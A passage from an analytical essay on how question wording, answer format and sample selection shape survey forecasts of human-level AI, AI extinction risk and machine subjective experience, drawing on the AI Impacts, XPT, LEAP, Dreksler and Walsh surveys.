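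If the gap depended on whether the question asked about tasks or occupations, it would still need explaining. For a random half of the tasks group, the organisers could add a sentence saying that "every task" includes physical work, managing people and deciding what to do next. They could also show some people both main questions at the end and ask whether one event could happen without the other. People who noticed a conflict could revise their dates, which would show whether they preferred the earlier or the later one.

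### Which date later papers cite

Comparing AI researchers with another group requires a single date for the researchers, and the choice between these two dates can determine the result. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that reported at least one of the forecasts, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both.

Seven articles taken from search rankings are a small, non-random sample. The writers may also have had good reasons for their choice, since the HLMI question had more than twice as many respondents and is closer to what most people mean by human-level AI. Either way, readers learn that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people around 2047, but not that a random third of the same researchers, asked about jobs, said 2116. Compared with a group whose date is 2060, the researchers look bold on the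 first figure and very cautious on the second.

The 2016 results show how far this can distort a comparison between groups. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues broke down both forecasts by where respondents had taken their undergraduate degrees:

| Undergraduate degree | Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | Years until a 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 | 104 |
| North America | 74 | 169 |

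People who had studied in Asia gave earlier dates on both questions. But if one organiser had asked the Asian group about occupations and another had asked the North American group about tasks, the published dates would have been 104 and 74 years away. The Asian group would have seemed more sceptical by 30 years.

Even when groups answer the same question, the size of the difference between them depends on its wording. The North Americans' date was 44 years later than the Asians' for tasks and 64 years later for occupations, but the ratio between the two forecasts fell from 2.5 to 1.6. Only 97 people answered the occupations question, so its regional figures are rough. The order of the regions changed for the job of AI researcher. Europeans gave the earliest date, 80 years away, followed by Asians at 109 and North Americans at 124.

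### One date or two

Adamczewski recommends combining the task and occupation forecasts into one. Presenting them separately may encourage careful readers to think about the difference, Adamczewski argues, but one headline figure will spread anyway, and having two lets people pick whichever suits their preconceptions. The combined forecast weights tasks and occupations equally by resampling the occupations answers, which are fewer. It gives a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2073, but rather than reporting only that year, Adamczewski recommends saying that full automation is unlikely (20 percent) by 2048 but probable (80 percent) by 2103.

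Grace and colleagues still reported the dates separately when the journal version appeared in October 2025. The disagreement is over whether both questions describe the same event. If they do, each gives a noisy measure of the same belief, and averaging the answers makes as much sense as averaging the two date formats. If respondents had two events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either one.

The 2073 date also depends on choices that have little to do with what researchers believe. Weighting every answer equally would give the tasks question about 69 percent of the total weight and make the date earlier. Adamczewski also combined people's curves by taking medians instead of means, so 2073 is not a simple average of the two published forecasts. He is only moderately confident that pooling the questions is an improvement.

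Pooling is easier to justify as a summary for the press than as a basis for comparing groups. Newspaper readers who would otherwise see only 2047 get a fairer impression from the pooled range. But if a group has forecast only the automation of all tasks, its date should be compared with 2047, not 2073. Pooled dates are comparable only if both groups answered both questions and the analyst weighted the questions the same way for each. Even then, two groups could have the same pooled date but differ by decades on both questions, in opposite directions.

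## Percentages, odds and vote shares as answers

Surveys about catastrophe usually ask how likely it is, not when it will happen, and people can answer in percentages or odds. During work on a forecasting tournament in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5 percent. The institute then asked the same people again, this time showing them examples of rare events and having them complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. By comparison, the two date formats moved AI researchers' median for HLMI by a factor of two.

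### The tournament and the public survey

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Both groups first gave forecasts in private, then joined teams where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

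In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview, the institute's research director explains that it set money aside for participants who proved accurate on questions due in 2024 and 2030, and gave prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. A prize for being right about 2100 would come too late to motivate people, so on the distant questions the institute also rewarded participants for closely predicting what the others would say. The headline figures come from a simpler, unrewarded question about each person's own belief.

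The graduates had a much lighter task, answering only some of the tournament's questions. The institute recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. According to Williams, who wrote up the tournament's forecasts of biological risks, the graduates came largely from the UK and the US.

| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, in percentages | Experts, in percentages | Public, in percentages | Public, in odds with examples |
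|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

When the public answers in percentages, it looks almost as worried as the experts and about five times as worried as the superforecasters. Karger's first reaction was that the institute could have asked random people on the internet instead of running the tournament. When the public answers in odds, it looks by far the least worried. The superforecasters' 1 percent is 150,000 times the public's 1 in 15 million, and the experts' 6 percent is 900,000 times as high.

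A reader who saw only the first public survey could conclude that the public has caught up with the specialists, while one who saw only the second could conclude that ordinary people dismiss a danger that specialists take seriously, even though the same 912 people answered both. The second conclusion also compares the public's odds with the other two groups' percentages, because the institute did not give the tournament participants both versions. The gap therefore includes the effect of the format as well as any difference in judgment, and the effect of the format is known only for the public.

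### Odds, examples and a second asking

Karger's team suspected that people who give a low probability often do not distinguish between, say, 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. They thought known probabilities would give people something to compare the probability of extinction with. The list of ten events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

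The institute surveyed the same people both times, so a change in who answered could explain the drop only if many of the more worried people didn't return. But everyone gave a percentage first, and someone who had answered "5 percent" may have taken the second question, with its list of very improbable events, as a hint that the first answer was too high. Randomly assigning each person to one version would have ruled this out.

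The second version also changed two things at once, so only two of the four possible combinations have a result:

| | Rare events as examples | No such examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentages** | not tried | 5% |
| **Odds** | 1 in 15 million | not tried |

Readers discussed this problem in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). One expected the examples to matter more than the odds format. Another expected odds to produce lower estimates even with hardly any examples, because people mostly associate odds with remote chances, such as winning the lottery, and percentages with events like elections. On this view, someone who means "possible, but extremely unlikely" might answer 1 percent in one format and 1 in a million in the other.

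The commenters sketched an experiment to decide between the two explanations. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for death by lightning. The other would answer in odds but see much more common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples are responsible, only the first group's answers should be very low.

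Karger has described a test of how the examples themselves affect answers. His team surveyed the public again with a new list that left out the least likely events, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. Both surveys asked for odds, so the list, and not only the format, mattered for these people. Karger was unsure how to interpret their answers, since they may be badly calibrated or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, the organiser chose their number when compiling the list.

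Percentages can mislead in the other direction, because many people treat 1 percent as the smallest number there is, and some treat much larger numbers as small. Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and settled on about 15 percent.

Examples can also raise an answer and bring it closer to the truth. During the podcast, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the real figure at around 1 in 50,000. One good guess is weak evidence, and lightning is similar to stings as a cause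 of death. Nobody has a comparable figure for human extinction, so someone who looks at the list has to decide whether extinction is more or less likely than a baby becoming president, and it's not obvious how.

Each of the public's two medians therefore depends on the particular question asked of people who, in most cases, had probably never needed to put a number on human extinction. The medians do not mark the upper and lower limits of a true opinion, and the lower one is not a correction of the higher.

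### Whether experts and superforecasters would move too

The size of the drop surprised the institute. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants than among the public. Most of the experts had already formed careful views on these risks, so the question influenced their answers less, and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities.

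A critic in the same discussion accepted this but replied that "less" could still be a great deal. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the employee would still be right, because the public's answers fell by almost six. But the table's figures for extinction from any cause would become 1 in 100,000 for superforecasters and about 1 in 170,000 for experts. The experts, whose percentage was six times as high, would then be the less worried group. The order would also reverse for extinction from AI alone, with 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 330,000 for experts.

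These shifts are invented, and nothing suggests that experts would react ten times as strongly as superforecasters. But the arithmetic shows that the tournament's best-known result, that experts worry more than superforecasters, could depend on the format even if format affects both groups much less than it affects the public. If the two groups shifted by the same factor, the ratio between them would stay at six.

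Some of the tournament's own results support the employee's view. The median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, so that group gave tiny numbers even when answering in percentages. Among their nonzero answers for extinction from AI by 2100, the highest probability was 100 billion times the lowest. People who type such numbers unprompted are presumably less likely to need a list of rare events.

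The participants also held on to their opinions under argument. Karger says that the AI experts lowered their estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 from 6 percent to 3 percent, while the superforecasters went from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. Months of debate changed the experts' estimate by a factor of two, whereas the second survey changed the public's estimate of the same event by a factor of 600,000. How much the two groups in the tournament converged depends on the measure. The gap between them fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Everyone gave percentages at both the start and the end of the tournament, so this stability doesn't show that their numbers would have held steady if the form of the answer had changed.

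The experts had also seen earlier estimates of the danger from AI. The background material listed seven, four of which were 5 percent. This list may have influenced the participants' answers as the list of rare events influenced the public's, but in the opposite direction. The experts' final median of 3 percent is close to those figures, but this could equally be because they knew the same literature or had written some of it.

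About 42 percent of the experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats extinction risk as a central concern. This fits the claim that the experts already had well-considered views, but it makes them less representative of their fields. Karger also notes a selection effect among the superforecasters. Three he tried to recruit declined because they thought the risks were not real and did not expect to enjoy forecasting them, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

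As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the odds version on either group, though Karger said it might. It had started to study the broader problem. Morris writes that people tend to ignore a very unlikely event until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight, so asking changes what the survey is meant to measure. The institute planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves when comparing tiny probabilities, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. It was also considering asking people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a given risk, such as that of being struck by lightning.

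Some defenders of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters cannot tell a 0.001 percent risk from one a thousand times smaller, governments should treat the smaller risk as if it were the larger. Karger makes a related point about cost-benefit calculations, which multiply a probability by the size of the loss. Changing the probability from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million divides the expected loss by 600,000.

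By the time of the podcast, Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment on events with recorded frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not know whether this finding would hold up. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

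The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* (2025) scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had come due. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public. So although the public's extinction forecasts fell between those of the two groups when everyone answered in percentages, that doesn't mean its forecasts are generally as good as theirs. But the scores don't show which of the two groups to believe about extinction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and how likely they thought existential catastrophes were.

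### A forecast of votes

LEAP, the panel that Murphy and colleagues run for the institute, used a less familiar answer format than odds, in which respondents predict the result of a vote. One question in its first survey described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. It then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one, at that date, "as best matching the general level of AI progress".

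The institute reported the results as probabilities in November 2025. *Introducing LEAP*, its forum announcement, stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid progress and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of the panel isn't a probability. Someone who expects 30 percent of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30 whether they are 51 or 99 percent sure of it. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55 percent of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

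An invented panelist, Carla, shows what happens to the numbers. Carla thinks there is a 20 percent chance that progress will be rapid. If it is, she expects 80 percent of the panel to recognise it and choose "rapid". If it isn't, she expects 10 percent to choose "rapid" anyway, since people disagree about such things. The share of "rapid" votes she should expect on average is

0.20 × 80 + 0.80 × 10 = 24 percent

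So her answer is 24, although her probability is 20. In general, let p be the probability of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if rapid progress happened, and b the share that would choose it if it did not. The expected share is then pa + (1 − p)b. To recover p from the share, an analyst needs a and b, which the survey did not ask about. The table gives the probability implied by the published 23 percent under different assumptions about a and b.

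| Panel choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Panel choosing "rapid" if it is not | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |

In the first row, the panel is unanimous and always right, so the vote share equals the probability. In the other rows, the published figure can be higher or lower than the probability. It can be 23 percent even for someone who considers rapid progress impossible, if that person expects 23 percent of the panel to vote for it whatever happens.

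Carla's 24 also assumes that she reports the average of the outcomes she considers possible, which is the best strategy under the institute's scoring rule because it penalises the square of the error. If the rule had penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would have been 10, the share she expects in the more likely case. Someone with the same belief who isn't thinking about scoring might also say 10, because they think it is the most likely outcome. Someone who misreads the question as asking for the chance of rapid progress would say 20. The same belief can therefore lead to an answer of 10, 20 or 24.

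That matters for comparing groups, because superforecasters, experts and the public all took the survey. Superforecasters have years of experience with scoring rules and may be more likely to work out an average, while members of the public may be more likely to give their own probability or the most likely result. Groups may also expect different things of the panel. If the public expects experts to agree with one another and the experts know that they don't, the two groups could give different vote shares even if they agreed completely about AI.

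One of the panel report's authors defended the format in a reply to Bouchard, speaking personally and not for the institute. No statistic will settle whether progress was "rapid", but the panel will vote in 2030, and the institute can pay people for accurate forecasts of the result. Judging a forecast by what a group of people later say is known as *intersubjective resolution*. The author argued that the results could still stand as probabilities if the text made clear that they were about which scenario reality would match best. Karger added that asking about the panel helps when a panelist is stubborn, because someone who will call progress rapid no matter what happens can still give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say.

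The defence explains well why the institute asked about votes, but it justifies the word "probability" only for a panel like the one in the first row of the table. Bouchard gave an example close to that case, in which a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted since the survey. The real share will be near 0 or near 100, so a person who thinks an eruption is 51 percent likely could sensibly answer either 100 or 51, the average of the two outcomes. Even if the panel agrees perfectly, then, the answer equals the probability only if respondents averaged, and the analyst doesn't know whether they did. Answers about AI progress are even harder to read as probabilities, because the panel is unlikely to be anywhere near unanimous about which of three long descriptions fits best.

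### How slow the slowest scenario was

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios, and it would apply even if the question had asked for probabilities. In the slow scenario, by the end of 2030 AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours. It can also book a week's family holiday and write a three-minute song that listeners would rate as highly as a major label's. In some modern homes, robots make coffee and load the dishwasher, though more slowly than most people and with occasional help. To count, AI must do these things about as reliably as human professionals and at no greater cost. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

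Bouchard regarded this as close to human-level AI and thought the lowest option should have been one in which progress stalls or creeps. Without such an option, a respondent who expected stagnation had to count it under "slow". The three scenarios might also have anchored respondents, making great progress seem normal and moving votes towards the two faster options. Bouchard later pointed out that forecasters on the site Metaculus, whom Bouchard considered optimistic about AI, did not expect comparable household robots until mid-2032.

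The author replied that "best matching" already covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that the panelists could understand this. The instructions acknowledged that people might disagree about what counted as slow, and told them to pick the closest description overall. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and tired respondents answer carelessly. The institute had tried versions that also described current capabilities, but these took more time. Other questions in the survey covered a wider range of outcomes. The author also noted that some people had made the opposite objection, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

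Both objections can be reasonable, because people disagreed in 2025 about what AI could already do. The scenario question mixes this disagreement with disagreement about the future. Two panelists who expect exactly the same AI in 2030 might choose different labels because one thinks AI was less capable in 2025. Whether the slow scenario turns out to be slow does not settle Bouchard's complaint, which is about how the options affected people's answers in 2025.

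The survey offers no evidence on that, because everyone saw the same three scenarios. When another commenter argued that the answers did not look biased, Bouchard replied that nobody could tell without a second version for comparison. This is correct, and it also means that the survey cannot confirm Bouchard's suspicion. The author said that the panel's surveys include tests of framing, with results to follow.

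Bouchard cited the public's odds in the 2022 tournament as proof that wording can change answers enormously. The author considered this a separate problem, peculiar to very small probabilities. That distinction seems right. People have trouble telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, but most have some feel for figures like 23 and 28 percent, and no change of scenarios could move those by a factor of 750,000. A shift of ten or fifteen points would still be enough to change which scenario looked most likely.

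### The revision of December 2025

The institute changed its text after Bouchard and a blogger who writes as titotal pressed the point about votes. By December 2, 2025, the report stated that the average expert expected "23% of LEAP panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors" the rapid scenario, and the institute had made the same correction to the forum announcement. The criticism concerned the scenario question, one of eighteen. Karger found it useful but did not believe that it had any large effect on the report's results, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence.

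The correction accurately describes the question the institute asked, but it doesn't show which question people answered. The first version of the report described the result as the chance of rapid progress, and a footnote described it as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", which is a third quantity. If the people who wrote the survey could mix up the three, so could respondents who had just read more than three pages of scenarios, and at least one of them, a superforecaster, has said that he did.

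## Studies that put the same questions to two groups

Few surveys have given both date formats to two kinds of forecaster. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues did so in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*.

### AI researchers and the public on machine experience

Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would first have subjective experience. They defined this as the ability to experience the world from a single point of view, including perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain. The AI researchers had published at leading AI venues in 2022, and about 6 percent of those who received the invitation took part. The public sample came from Prolific and matched the US population on sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

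About half of each group answered in the fixed-years format, giving percentages for 2024, 2034 and 2100. The other half typed the calendar years in which they thought the chance would be 10, 50 and 90 percent. These are the medians:

| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that one exists in 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance that one exists in 2100 | 70% | 60% |
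| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

The two groups gave similar answers except at the latest dates and highest probabilities, where the question format changed which group appeared more confident. In the fixed-years format, researchers gave machine experience a 70 percent chance by 2100, compared with the public's 60 percent. In the fixed-probabilities format, the public's date for a 90 percent chance was a quarter of a century earlier than the researchers'. A survey that used only one format would have missed this reversal.

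When Dreksler and colleagues compared the groups' average answers within each format, neither the difference for 2100 (p = .21) nor the difference in the 90 percent date (p = .53) was statistically significant. The public's average 90 percent date (2282) is later than the researchers' (2254), even though its median is earlier, because a few people typed years many centuries away. Such answers also separated the averages for the even-odds date, which are 2179 for the public and 2101 for researchers, although both medians are 2050.

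### Curves that cross near 50 percent

Dreksler and colleagues also pooled the formats. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers and read off the date at which it reached 50 percent. These dates did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .383) or between the two formats (p = .882).

The second result is surprising because the fixed-years format doubled the forecast wait in the surveys about HLMI. But the test covered only the 50 percent point, and the fitted curves differ widely on either side of it. The table gives the average probability that such a system exists by each year.

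| Year | Researchers, fixed years | Researchers, fixed probabilities | Public, fixed years | Public, fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 4% | 22% | 5% |
| 2034 | 36% | 26% | 39% | 30% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% | 51% | 54% |
| 2100 | 66% | 77% | 64% | 78% |
| 2200 | 76% | 90% | 72% | 87% |

People in the fixed-years format gave higher chances for the near future and lower chances for the distant future. The curves for the two formats cross a little before 2050, at about 50 percent, so both formats give about the same date for a 50 percent chance. At most other dates, the format mattered far more than the group. In 2100, for example, the format changed the researchers' average by 11 points and the public's by 14, while the groups differed by only one or two points within either format.

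This pattern also differs from the one for HLMI, where fixed years gave later dates at 10 percent as well as at 50. Using the HLMI shift to correct these forecasts would move the early part of the curve in the wrong direction. The high early numbers most likely come from the question about 2024. Many people are unwilling to rule out that a system with experiences exists today, and a quarter of the public put the chance at 25 percent or more. But people think about the future when asked in what year it is 10 percent likely that one "will exist". Three quarters of the public named 2027 or later, although the answer box accepted any year from 1950.

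The published tests compare the groups with the formats pooled, the formats with the groups pooled, and the groups within each format. None of them tests the format-by-group interaction, which is whether the format shifted one group's answers more than the other's. The fitted averages suggest that this interaction was small, since the format shifts in the two groups differ by at most about three points in the table. But the sampling error on the raw gap between the groups in 2100 is about that large for the fixed-years format alone, so the true interaction could be several points or zero.

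Fitting the curves also changed who was in the comparison. Dreksler and colleagues had planned to use gamma curves, as AI Impacts does, but dropped them because they fitted poorly. They tried up to four more flexible types of curve for each person and kept the first that came within a year, or within one percentage point, of every answer. They excluded 109 people, about 9 percent, because none of the curves met this standard.

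The public's average for 2100 rises from 58 percent in the raw fixed-years answers to 64 in the fitted curves, and the researchers' average rises from 61 to 66. The remaining curves pass very close to people's answers, so the rise must come mostly from losing people who gave low probabilities among the 9 percent dropped. The public apparently lost more of them than the researchers did. The gap between the groups' medians for 2100 shrinks from ten points in the raw answers to one point after fitting. The pooled result that the groups agree is therefore based on a sample with fewer sceptics than the original.

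### No way to answer "never"

People in the fixed-probabilities format had to type a year and could not choose "never", which Dreksler and colleagues warn may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable. A separate question asked everyone how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would never exist. The median researcher said 10 percent and the median member of the public 25 percent. This was the clearest difference between the groups on any question about when or whether such a system would exist (p < .001).

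A person who gives "never" more than a 10 percent chance has no 90 percent date, and one who gives it more than 50 percent has no 50 percent date either. A quarter of the public put "never" at 70 percent or higher. These people could have typed an absurdly distant year, but the analysts removed years from 9999 onwards and few answers are missing, so most of them must have typed an ordinary year.

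The quartiles show how common this was. At least half of the public put "never" at 25 percent or more, and at least three quarters of those in the fixed-probabilities format gave a 90 percent date of 2150 or sooner. The public's average for "never" was about 37 percent in both formats, so it is reasonable to assume that answers of 25 percent or more were equally common in each. If so, at least a quarter of the public in the fixed-probabilities format gave the event both a 90 percent chance of happening by 2150 and at least a 25 percent chance of never happening.

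The fixed-years answers were much more consistent. The public's average chance for 2100 was 58 percent and its average for "never" was 37, which leaves 5 percent for after 2100. The researchers' figures were 61 and 27, leaving 12. This format let people express doubt, and the public's greater doubt lowered its figure for 2100. In the other format that doubt did not show up in the answers, which would make the public look more confident than it was and could explain why the groups swapped places at the far end. This explanation fits the numbers, but the swap is so weak that it may not need explaining.

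Even the fixed-years answers no longer showed doubt about whether the event would ever happen once curves were fitted to them, because every fitted curve eventually reaches 100 percent. Someone who gave 30 percent by 2100 and 70 percent for "never" had no date by which they thought the event had an even chance of happening, but a curve fitted to their answers would have given them one.

### The same people and a menu of years

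Before defining subjective experience in detail, Dreksler and colleagues asked everyone for the earliest year in which an AI system would be more likely than not to have each of eight mental capacities. The choices were 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" and "never". For subjective experience, 59 percent of researchers chose 2024 or 2034.

Some minutes later, half of these researchers typed the year in which they thought machine experience had a 50 percent chance. Their median was 2050, so at most half named 2034 or earlier. The menu had no options between 2034 and 2100, and someone with 2050 in mind may have picked 2034 because it was nearer. The fuller definition may also have made some people more cautious, so the menu may not fully explain the difference.

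The groups differed on the menu in ways that depended on the capacity:

| Capacity | Researchers: "2024" | Public: "2024" | Researchers: "never" | Public: "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 40% | 59% | 1% | 6% |
| Perception and awareness | 41% | 25% | 2% | 18% |
| Subjective experience | 17% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| Emotions | 6% | 5% | 26% | 52% |

The public was much more likely than the researchers to say that AI was already intelligent, meaning able to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments, but much less likely to say that it already perceived the world. An organiser who asked about only one capacity could have reported that the public was more likely than the researchers, less likely or equally likely to say AI already had it, depending on the capacity.

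Wording mattered within the researchers' group too. Late in the survey, 254 of them estimated the chance that AI systems able to feel pain and suffering would exist by 2100, and the median was 40 percent. The median for subjective experience had been 70 percent, although the definition of that term also mentioned pain. If the public had been asked about subjective experience and the researchers only about suffering, the public would have looked 20 points more confident.

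Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to guess the typical answer in each group. With fixed probabilities, the median answer in both groups was 2050. Each group guessed its own median correctly but expected the other's to be earlier, with the researchers guessing 2040 for the public and the public guessing 2035 for the researchers. In the fixed-years format, the researchers' median guess was 50 percent by 2034 for both groups, when the real figures were 25 and 30 percent. Some who guessed 50 percent may have meant that they had no idea.

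### Experts and newspaper readers in 2017

An earlier study, Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), found a large gap between experts and other people. Walsh gave the same questionnaire to 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public. The last question asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents chose from a menu of 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never".

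| Chance | AI experts | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

All respondents had the same format and the same menu of dates, which included "never". The experts' medians for a 90 percent chance fall after 2100, the last date on the menu, so the exact years depend on how Walsh converted "after 2100" into a number. Under any conversion, though, those medians are at least forty years later than the readers' median of 2060.

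Before giving dates, respondents to the same questionnaire said whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. The robotics experts picked 29 on average, the AI experts 31 and the readers 36.5. People who picked more occupations also tended to give earlier dates. The groups came in the same order on the yes-or-no questions as on the menu of years, which makes it less likely that the menu created the gap between them.

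A bigger worry is what the groups had read beforehand. The readers found the survey through a link at the end of an article about Libratus, a computer program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players. The article also described a well-known study that estimated 47 percent of US employment was at risk of automation. Readers who clicked the link had just seen a vivid case for fast progress and were interested enough to finish the article. The experts were instead recruited as conference authors and society fellows. Walsh concluded that the public's expectations may need dampening, but the survey can't separate what the public thinks from what people think after reading that article.

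Groups that answer identical questions can also differ in effort, as on the monthly panel that Murphy and colleagues run. That panel's framing tests could show whether framing affects the groups differently, if part of each group sees each version and the results are reported separately for each group.

### Years or ratios

Counted from 2017, Walsh's AI experts expected to wait 18 years for a 10 percent chance, 44 years for a 50 percent chance and 92 years for a 90 percent chance. The readers expected to wait 9, 22 and 43 years. The gap grows from 9 to 22 to 49 years, but the experts' wait is about twice as long as the readers' at each probability.

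The choice between comparing forecasts by ratio and by gap in years reflects an assumption about what the groups disagree on. If one group thinks progress is twice as fast, it will halve the time to every milestone, and the ratio will be constant. If the groups agree about speed but one expects an extra obstacle, such as a ten-year halt, the gap in years will be constant. Walsh's numbers look like a disagreement about speed.

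The regional differences among AI researchers in 2016 follow neither pattern. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used where respondents got their undergraduate degrees as a rough proxy for where they came from, and many of those educated in Asia were working elsewhere by then. The table gives the years until a 50 percent chance.

| Event | Asia | North America | Gap in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
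| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 9.6 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 14.6 | 1.1 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 30 | 74 | 44 | 2.5 |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 104.2 | 168.6 | 64.4 | 1.6 |

Whether the gap between regions is measured in years or as a ratio matters for single jobs as much as for the two general questions. The gap in years is almost the same for retail sales and surgery, but the North Americans' wait is twice as long as the Asians' for retail sales and only a third longer for surgery. The regions agree on truck driving. If Asian researchers generally believed that AI was moving faster, they would have given a shorter wait for truck driving too, so "Asian researchers are more optimistic" describes some of these answers much better than others.

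Many of the differences between rows may be noise. If the 97 people who answered the question about all occupations had the same regional mix as the whole survey, only about 30 of them had studied in Asia and about 25 in North America.

### Could the formats explain the regional gap?

Respondents in 2016 received one of the two date formats at random, but random assignment can still leave an uneven split in groups this small. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues therefore controlled for format in their regression on HLMI dates. Region multiplied the expected wait by 2.9 (plausible range about 1.9 to 4.3), and format multiplied it by 1.4 (just above 1 to about 1.95).

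Format could not have produced the whole gap. The waits of 30 and 74 years differ by a factor of 2.5. Even if everyone educated in Asia had answered fixed-probability questions and everyone educated in North America had answered fixed-year questions, dividing out the format's factor of 1.4 would still leave a factor of more than 1.7.

The regression has a single term for format, which assumes that the format stretches every region's dates by the same factor. It may not, so the regional gap could be wider in one format than in the other. The 2023 survey is large enough to check this, with 624 HLMI forecasts from people educated in Asia and 414 from people educated in North America.

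The 44-year regional gap from 2016 and the 11-year gap that Grace and colleagues found in 2023 can't be compared directly, because the first is between Asia and North America and the second is between Asia and all the other regions together. The Asian group can be roughly compared with the whole sample in both years. In 2016 the Asian group expected to wait 30 years and the whole sample 45. In 2023 the whole sample expected to wait 24 years, and an 11-year gap between the Asian group and the rest would put the Asian group at about 17. The difference between the Asian group and the whole sample fell from 15 years to about 7, but the Asian group's wait changed little as a share of the whole sample's, from around two thirds to about 70 percent.

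In the 2023 survey, a regional gap also appeared with one wording but not with another. Everyone divided 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent both among people educated in Asia and among people educated in North America. Respondents also received one of three direct questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This time the Asian median was 10 percent, while the North American and European medians stayed at 5 percent.

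The direct questions cover more than extinction and do not make people divide a fixed total among good and bad outcomes. Either difference could affect one group's answers more than another's. Most people also answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few people change their minds.

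## Comparisons drawn from separate surveys and forecasts

Few studies use the same questions for two groups, so people who want to know which group expects AI soonest usually compare numbers from different sources. They might compare a survey of researchers with a forecasting website, or a poll of voters with a blog post.

### Four forecasts of advanced AI

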